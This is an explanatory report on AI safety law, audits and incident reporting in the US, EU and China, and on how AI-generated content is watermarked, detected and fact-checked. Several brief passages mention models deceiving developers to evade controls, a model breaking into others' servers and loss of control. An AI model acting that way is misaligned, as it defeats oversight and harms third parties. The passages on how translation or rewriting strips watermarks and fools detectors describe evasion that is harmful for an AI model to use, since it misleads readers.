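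Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They can be fined for breaking a promise in it, which was not true of the voluntary commitments, but vague promises remain hard to enforce.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but requires faster reports. Developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Both states could still miss incidents like those of summer 2026, because their definitions mostly require actual harm, such as an injury, unless the model deceived its developer to get around controls. If a model broke into a stranger's servers without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it.

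### Hiring an auditor

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers will have to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. This requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, a year after whistleblower protection and a duty to file company details with the state (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

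Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The fines are small for companies of this size. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a first fine for skipping an audit might be no more than the audit would have cost. The state does not license auditors, and developers will choose and pay their own, as the factories in Gujarat did.

California has started with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Jerry McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bills, had amended them to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful "because we want them to let us back in". A registry would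 help developers find qualified evaluators, but registered evaluators would still have to worry about being invited back.

Newsom asked a group of experts whether the leading developers should have to let evaluators work inside their companies, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. The group's November report recommended state-assigned auditors and 48-hour incident reports, but lawmakers have not acted on these recommendations. Virginia's legislature considered licensing verification organisations in 2026 but opted for a study instead.

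### When Europe's code calls for outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Act lets developers do the testing themselves. The provisions for outside evaluators are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

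A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for each systemic risk before release. It may skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

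The developer judges for itself whether an exception applies, but has to justify the decision to the Commission's AI Office. The exception for similar models makes sense for a minor update, but it could become a large loophole if developers describe each new model as a small step from the last. The shortage of evaluators makes the other exception easier to use, at least until more people enter the field.

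After releasing a model, signatories to the code should also give outside researchers free access to it, including versions with fewer safeguards, and should not retaliate against those who publish findings in good faith. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but it can propose another way to do so.

### Certificates for high-risk systems

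European law treats some uses of AI, such as a bank using Heron to decide who gets a loan, as high-risk whatever the model. The provider must show that the system meets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among others.

Once these rules apply in full, the provider will check its own system and declare that it complies for most of these uses, including hiring and credit. An approved outside body must check some biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the provider has not fully applied official standards. Outside bodies also check AI in products that already need their approval, such as many medical devices.

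The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Who can block a model now?

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. These powers are strong, but the Commission has to find a problem before it can order a fix, and by then Europeans may have been using Heron for months. The proceedings it reportedly plans against Anthropic and OpenAI would show how willing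 it is to use its powers.

China checks earlier. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. A model that a company uses only internally is exempt. A company that wants to launch its own chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It assesses the model, or hires someone to do so, against a national standard. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
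2. It also tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should.
3. It sends the results to the internet regulator in its province, along with its blocked keywords, its rules for labelling training data and a way to try the model.
4. The provincial regulator reviews the file, may test the model itself, and passes the case to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national regulator.
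5. If the national regulator accepts the filing, the company gets a number to display and can launch.

A company building on a model that has already been through this process needs only a simpler local registration. Companies must separately register the algorithm behind the service.

The procedure is officially a filing, but it works like a licence because the company cannot lawfully launch without it. It shows that a government can review a large number of models before release. The 31 risks focus much more on what a chatbot might tell the public, beginning with politically forbidden content, than on whether it could hack a power company. The officials who review an AI system are also censoring its future output. A democratic country could require fixed tests before release without copying the list of forbidden answers, but it would then need tests for dangers that are much harder to measure.

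### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The most developed federal proposal in the United States is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

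That second check addresses the problem with Responsible Care, where a company could pass an honest inspection against a weak code. The verifier would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The verifier would examine internal use as well as public releases. The verifier could not itself stop Heron, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

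To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers with something to lose will keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also likes that the bill does not write technical standards into law.

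The threat of losing a licence may be weaker than this suggests. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could stay in business for years before anyone had reason to doubt its work. Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, and the need for a certificate did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

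Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants lawmakers to decide first what an audit should measure, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the same calculation as in the Heron example, and because it depends on the same unknown probability, two careful verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

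The bill would also be slow to have any effect. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and officials used all 180 days, the developers' deadline would fall in mid-2028 or later. Officials could raise the bill's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models built with less computing power.

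### Four ways to stop a model

Other American proposals differ mainly in how much power they would give the government, and how quickly it could use that power.

| Proposal | Who checks, and who approves the checkers | When the government could block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | When the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks |
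| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | When a federal court agrees that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides much the same rules, and stops states from suspending models over such risks |
| Senate negotiators' plan | The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions | When a model is unsafe | Overrides state AI laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Until the department approves it | No override reported |

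*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) and *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describe the Senate plan, which senators were still debating in September.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft define a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds apply to potential harm, so the government could act before that harm occurs. They are still high, and Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would not meet them. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

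Suppose a verifier warns that Heron could help someone attack hospitals. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could immediately suspend the model for up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger were too imminent to allow it. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

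Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would not defer to the department or to the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also sets no standards for evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

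Anthropic has some reason to want a court involved, since the government suspended Fable 5 in June and never explained why it lifted the suspension. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a president could use against a disfavoured company. He also thinks Anthropic's draft bill gives auditors better access than the FRONTIER Act does, and likes that it would keep them employed continuously.

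Even so, the FRONTIER Act seems to handle this better. A wrongful suspension would cost the developer weeks of sales, but a delay in court could allow irreversible harm. The bill also limits political abuse by requiring written reasons and expiry dates and letting courts review final orders. Other federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure.

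Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to block a model needs safeguards but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the company was working on ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. Anthropic also plans to rewrite the part of its bill that covers state law, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

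The strictest proposal is Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks and require companies to get government approval before releasing other advanced models. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). Developers would also need permits to work on advanced AI and would have to open their data centres to a new department (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026).

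This would avoid the problem of developers picking their own checkers. But the department would need far more technical staff than the government has now, and it would decide both what counts as advanced AI and who may build it. The bill was still in committee in November.

### Should federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors meant it to override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws. But if Congress passed this version before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin.

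Technology companies argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small businesses. Schruers's trade group has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The argument is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state laws are very similar and small businesses do not train frontier models.

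Opponents worry more that the rules will stay fixed while the technology changes. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year override in an earlier draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, whose own AI safety bill had failed after the White House opposed it, said in December that three years "is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act as introduced sets no expiry date for its override, which makes this objection stronger.

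Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On November 19, Trahan's office published the outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they protect people more than the federal law does. This could cause disputes over which law is more protective, for example if a state required faster incident reports but weaker audits. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps to build better AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

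In September, OpenAI endorsed a federal bill's requirement for independent audits of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind.

That has not been enough to move the bill out of committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Trahan may go ahead alone. Any bill Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. None of the three speakers on the December panel that Keith covered was confident of a comprehensive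 law within a year.

### International declarations

Governments have also called for outside review without requiring it. Jefferson Public Radio, citing Finland's foreign ministry, reports that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement in favour of independent AI evaluations. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries could join California and use their combined economic weight to press the largest developers to follow it.

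On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

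## How can generated content be marked and traced?

People can check whether Heron wrote the article about the town's drinking water by looking for a signed record in the file or a hidden pattern in the content, if the company behind the AI tool added either. Otherwise they need software that guesses from the content alone. A law that makes Heron's developer hire an auditor does not help them find out who wrote the article.

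### Signed metadata

An image file can hold text about the picture, such as when someone made it and with what camera or program. This text is called metadata, and an AI tool can use it to record that it made the picture. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so the tool also has to sign the record, roughly like this:

1. The tool makes the picture and writes a record of how it did so.
2. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the picture. Almost any change to the picture would change the hash.
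3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key that the tool's maker controls, and attaches everything to the file.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recalculate the hash and check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

The main standard for marking generated content is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Cameras can also use it to sign photographs. According to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, LinkedIn readers can click the small "CR" badge on a picture to see what software or camera produced it.

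The signature exposes changes, but it cannot stop anyone from deleting the record. A screenshot produces a new file without it. Social networks often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*). So the method works only if the toolmaker signs the file, every program that later edits it keeps the record, and the platform reads the record and shows it to people. Text copied from a chat window has no place for a record.

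### Watermarks in pictures and text

A watermark is part of the content itself. To watermark a picture, software can change many pixels by amounts too small to see, or build a pattern into the random noise that the model turns into the picture. A matching detector looks for the pattern. Watermarks such as Google's SynthID can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

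In text, the pattern has to be in the choice of words. At most points in a sentence, a model could use any of several words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured words and others, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to pick a favoured one. Readers don't notice this, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words.

Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary, and someone checks a passage of 200 words. A human writer who doesn't know the key would use about 100 favoured words. The standard deviation is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the passage contains 130 favoured words, its z-score, the distance from the expected number in standard deviations, is

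z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Chance alone would produce 130 or more favoured words in only about one in 75,000 such passages, so the passage very probably carries the watermark. The calculation simplifies by treating each word as a separate coin toss, but it still shows the effects of editing and copying.

| What happens to the text | Favoured words | z | How often chance gives as many |
|---|---|---|---|
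| Nobody changes the passage | 130 of 200 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| Someone replaces half of the words | About 115 of 200 | 2.1 | 1 in 50 |
| Someone replaces all of the words | About 100 of 200 | 0 | About half the time |
| Someone copies only 40 words | 26 of 40 | 1.9 | 1 in 25 |
| Someone checks a whole article of 800 words | 520 of 800 | 8.5 | Practically never |

The pattern in a long article survives copying and pasting, because the words stay the same. But Infostart reports that it practically disappears if someone translates the text into another language and back, or has a different model rewrite it. The method also needs words that the model is free to choose, and a table of lead readings or a quotation from the mayor has few of them.

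The company that runs the model has to add the watermark, and it usually has to provide the detector too, because publishing the key would let anyone remove the watermark or add it to someone else's text. A reader may therefore need a different detector for each company's tools. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can often skip the watermarking step.

Companies can also log what their tools produce, or store a fingerprint, which is a short code that still matches after small changes to a picture. YouTube uses fingerprints to find copyrighted material. A log could identify text even without a watermark, but the company would have to store what customers wrote with its tools, which is bad for their privacy.

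### Guessing from the content alone

A classifier is a program trained on many examples to tell AI-generated content from human work. People can use it without help from the company whose tool made the content, so it can be used on unmarked content.

The best text classifiers have become quite good. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages that people had written before 2022, and on passages of similar length by three frontier models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages when the models worked from a simple instruction. When the models imitated an author's style from five sample passages, the classifiers missed 10% to 18% of the AI passages overall and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing.

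Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, reports that software for "humanising" AI text can cause classifiers to make mistakes, as can new models and natural changes in how people write.

Even a small error rate can lead to many false accusations. Suppose a news website receives 10,000 articles, of which AI wrote 500. If its classifier catches 90% of the AI articles and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, it will flag 450 AI articles and 95 human ones.

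| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Written by people | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

So 17% of the flags are wrong, although the classifier wrongly flags only about 1% of human-written articles. If AI had written just 50 of the articles, the classifier would flag 45 articles correctly and about 100 wrongly.

A detector that flagged none of 495 human passages may still have this problem, because one that wrongly flags 0.6% of human writing would pass that test about one time in 20. On this website, a detector with that error rate would wrongly flag 57 people. A flag is a good reason to ask an author for notes and drafts, but it is not proof.

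Some detectors on the market are much worse. AFP's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanize' scam* describes one that rated a human-written report about the US-Iran war as 88% AI and then offered to remove the traces of AI for up to $9.99.

*These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (The New York Times, 2026) found that image classifiers did better on real images than on fakes, and that most missed AI edits to real photographs. The White House had posted an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, and most of the classifiers judged it to be real. A small edit gives a classifier less to detect than a wholly generated picture does, but it can mislead viewers just as badly.

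### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide AI tools and people who publish with them. Providers must mark the text, images, sound and video their tools produce so that software can detect them as AI-generated. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as is technically feasible.

Anyone who uses such a tool professionally must label deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear real. If a work is obviously artistic or satirical, a discreet notice is enough. Professional users must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

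The duty to mark applies to finished products, not to models. In the Heron example, it falls on the software firm that built the reporter's writing tool, although Heron's developer is in a better position to build in a watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues worry that this burdens small firms, when the rule would be easier to enforce on the few companies that make the underlying models.

Tools that only correct spelling or grammar are exempt from the marking requirement. Translation tools are also exempt, but tools that summarise or substantially rewrite a text are not, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The translation exemption makes sense for human authors who want to reach foreign readers, but it leaves a gap, because translation can destroy a text watermark and the tool does not have to add a new one. MediaNews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować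 treści* (2026) reports that very short outputs and computer code also need no marking.

Private individuals do not have to label generated content, even deepfakes they post on social media, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2026). The provider of the tool used to make a deepfake must still mark it, even if the tool is free and open-source. Viewers will then see a label only if the platform finds the mark and decides to show one.

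These duties began on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the rules on high-risk systems, gave tools already on the market until December 2 to start marking. That period has ended, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms, but there has been almost no time to see whether the older tools comply. Nobody has to mark pictures, sound or video from before August 2, but text on public matters needs a label if it is published after that date, even if AI wrote it earlier.

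The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office enforces Article 50 for products whose maker also built the underlying model and for tools inside the largest platforms, while national authorities handle the rest, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). Some of these authorities are very new; Poland's, for example, could not impose fines until October 28.

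### The June 2026 code

The Act does not specify how to mark generated content. To fill this gap, six experts appointed by the AI Office drafted a voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on June 10. Following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with Article 50, though authorities can still investigate the company.

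The experts concluded that no single method is good enough for most content. Signatories must therefore use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. The news-technology body IPTC (2026) notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. Plain text needs only a watermark, and texts shorter than 200 tokens are exempt because current methods cannot mark them reliably.

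Signatories must also offer free detectors for their own marks. By February 2, 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, for instance by adding a public signal to each file that shows which detector to use. This should spare people from trying every company's detector. But companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts such as journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, since a wrong result could mislead people. A resident who wonders about the water article might have to ask one of them. Classifiers are optional under the code because the experts did not consider them mature enough. That seems reasonable, given how easily style imitation fooled classifiers in Epoch AI's test.

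The marks are supposed to withstand ordinary editing, including cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. This is difficult for text, and the requirement applies only as far as technically feasible. Each company tests its own marks, using internal benchmarks of its choice until recognised ones exist. It may invite independent experts to help but doesn't have to. Authorities can ask for the results and for access to the tools, so a public body can check this self-regulation afterwards.

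Platforms are the weakest point because the code only encourages them to preserve metadata, and no label can appear if they delete it. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the toolmaker, the platform or anyone else would be liable if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely.

According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the code by November 18, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking. These include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, which refused to sign the code on general-purpose models in 2025. Midjourney and xAI, which both run popular image generators, are not on the list. They have to comply with Article 50 anyway, but Faegre Drinker expects authorities to examine non-signatories more closely.

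### California and China

The California AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50. It requires providers of AI tools with at least 1 million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and sound, let users add a visible label, and offer a public detector. It does not cover text, so the water article would need no mark in California. But it gave tools already on the market no extra four months to comply, and from January 1, 2027, it goes further than the European code by requiring large platforms to read marks and show labels.

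China's labelling measures took effect earlier, on September 1, 2025. They cover text, images, sound and video, and require both a visible or audible notice and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and add a notice when they find one, or when they suspect that AI made the content. This puts more work on platforms than the European rules do, and platforms that act on suspicion will sometimes label a real photograph as probably fake.

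South Korea, India and some other American states are also developing or enforcing such rules, according to The Nation's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* (2026).

### Do companies mark what their tools make?

Most image generators did not mark their images before the laws requiring it took effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used generators, making at least two pictures with each. One prompt asked for a PhD student and the other for a deepfake of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and known watermarks, and read each provider's documentation.

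A study of 50 image generators found machine-readable marks from only 19 (38%). Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used a hidden watermark. Nine generators put a visible mark on the picture, but five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. The researchers may have missed watermarks that companies kept secret, so the true share with hidden marks could be higher.

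Large companies were much better at marking generated images than small ones. Eight of the ten generators from companies that had built their own models used some machine-readable mark. But these marks were often missing when other firms built products on the same models. Of ten tools on Hugging Face, only two produced marked images, although several of the underlying models came from developers that used watermarks in their own products. This supports the argument for building the watermark into the model.

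Detectors were still scarce after the laws took effect. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 large providers of AI tools. Seven appeared to have no public detector, although California's law already required one. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's tool, though these are the easiest images for a company to detect.

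### Do platforms show the marks?

In an October 2025 audit, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content: Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

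| Platform | AI-generated items with a label, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether an item got a label depended on the platform, the tool that made the item and the device used to upload it. Some failures began before the upload, because Meta's image tool did not seem to add C2PA records for platforms to read.

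These rates probably overstate how well the platforms perform. All the test items came from three large companies that had promised to mark their output, and nobody had tried to remove the marks. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds none. However, both audits took place before the new laws applied. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that several large companies, including Meta and TikTok, have introduced detectors in recent months. Repeating the audit in 2027, when California's duty for platforms has begun, would show whether legal duties work better than promises did.

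### Generated does not mean false

Bontcheva and colleagues state in their code that labels are meant to tell people that content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. The reporter might use Heron to draft the water article, check every figure against the laboratory's results and publish an accurate article that still carries a watermark. Another reporter might miscopy the lead level by hand, and no detector would find anything. A genuine photograph of brown tap water could carry a valid C2PA record from the camera and still mislead readers if the caption gave the wrong town.

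Labelling AI-generated content does not always prevent harm. An AI-generated sexual image of a real person harms that person even if it has a perfect label and nobody believes it is real.

People may also read too much into a missing label. If half the pictures in someone's feed are AI-generated and the platform labels 14% of those, as Instagram did in the March audit, 46% of the unlabeled pictures are still AI-generated. The viewer has learned almost nothing about the unlabeled pictures, but may trust them more because others have labels.

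Somebody could also copy an AI watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it. A politician could do this to an embarrassing photograph, for example, so the code requires companies to test whether their marks resist this kind of forgery.

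## What do editors check before publishing generated text?

Someone has to call the laboratory to check the figure for lead in Heron's article about the town's drinking water. Newspapers do this as part of editing. European law now also relies on such editing, because publishers may leave AI-generated text unlabelled if a person has properly reviewed it.

### From commissioning to complaints

An editor commissions the water article by deciding that the subject deserves one and choosing who will write it. When the draft arrives, the reporter or a fact-checker compares its figures with the laboratory's results and calls the resident it quotes. A second reader, who had no part in the writing, looks for mistakes, gaps and legal risks. Someone with the power to reject the article then approves it. After publication, readers can ask for a correction, and in many countries they can also complain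 to a press council, which uses a code of conduct to judge complaints.

Nearly all of these people work for the publisher, and publishers fund many press councils, so this is mostly self-regulation. AI makes self-regulation harder to do well, because a reporter who would know if they had made up a quote themselves may believe one that Heron made up in a draft. The second reader looks mainly for things that seem wrong, and a language model's inventions usually seem right. Editors therefore have to check the draft line by line against its sources, which can use up the time that AI saved.

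By January 2023, the technology site CNET had published 77 articles drafted with AI, mostly about personal finance. It said an editor had reviewed and fact-checked each one, but after other journalists found errors, CNET went through the articles again and corrected 41. Many of the corrections were small, but one article had given the interest earned in a year on $10,000 saved at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300.

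Nobody in the Chicago Sun-Times newsroom checked the summer supplement that the paper carried on May 18, 2025. It recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist, including a climate novel credited to Isabel Allende. The supplement came from King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers, and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried it too. The freelancer who wrote the list admitted to 404 Media that it came from AI and that nobody had checked it. The freelancer, King Features and both newspapers could each have looked up the titles in a few minutes, but each could assume that someone else had done so.

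Later that year Wired removed an article by a supposed freelancer who had apparently used AI to make it up. The magazine already had good procedures but had not followed them. It said the article had not gone through a proper fact-check or a second edit from a senior editor.

### Rules at three newsrooms and a press council

Large news organisations disagree about how much AI may write, but all of them keep people responsible for the result.

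| Organisation | When AI may write | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press (2023 rules) | Staff may experiment with chatbots but not write anything for publication with them | Staff, who must treat AI output as unvetted source material |
| The Guardian (2023 principles) | Significant AI-generated parts need a specific benefit and a senior editor's permission | People oversee the work, and the paper tells readers about it |
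| The New York Times (2024 principles) | AI may assist, starting from facts that journalists have vetted | Editors review the result, and the paper explains substantial uses |
| German Press Council | Its code does not forbid any use | The publication, for all its editorial content, however it was made |

AP has since relaxed its practice. For example, it has used AI to translate stories into Spanish, with an editor involved and a note for readers.

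The German council's rule is the simplest and will probably stay useful longest, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do in a given year. A newspaper cannot excuse an invented quote by blaming Heron. But the council mostly acts on complaints, so readers usually have to notice the mistake first, and few residents will know the correct lead level. The council also cannot fine anyone. Its strongest sanction is a public reprimand, which the publication is expected to print.

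### How much do American newspapers use AI?

Small newspapers have fewer people to do this checking, and they seem to use AI more. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, the classifier that flagged none of the human passages in Epoch AI's test. It classified 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

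| Articles | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| In languages other than English | 31.0% |

Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, which benefits from news about undisclosed AI use. Still, false alarms probably explain little of the result. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release, or 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 190 articles in the main collection, but it flagged about 17,000. A second classifier, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88% of a sample of 1,000.

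The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only 7 disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had one that allowed it, and 2 had one that banned it. A classifier cannot show what a reporter used AI for, so some of the undisclosed uses may have been trivial. A reporter can also publish AI-written text unknowingly, for instance when a school official sends a quote written by a chatbot.

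Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles that the classifier flagged as AI-generated and 100 that it judged to be human-written. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. The errors included false quotes, wrong statistics and wrong dates. AI may not account for the whole gap, because its use is most common at small papers, which may also check their human-written articles less carefully. Either way, a proper fact-check should have caught many of these claims.

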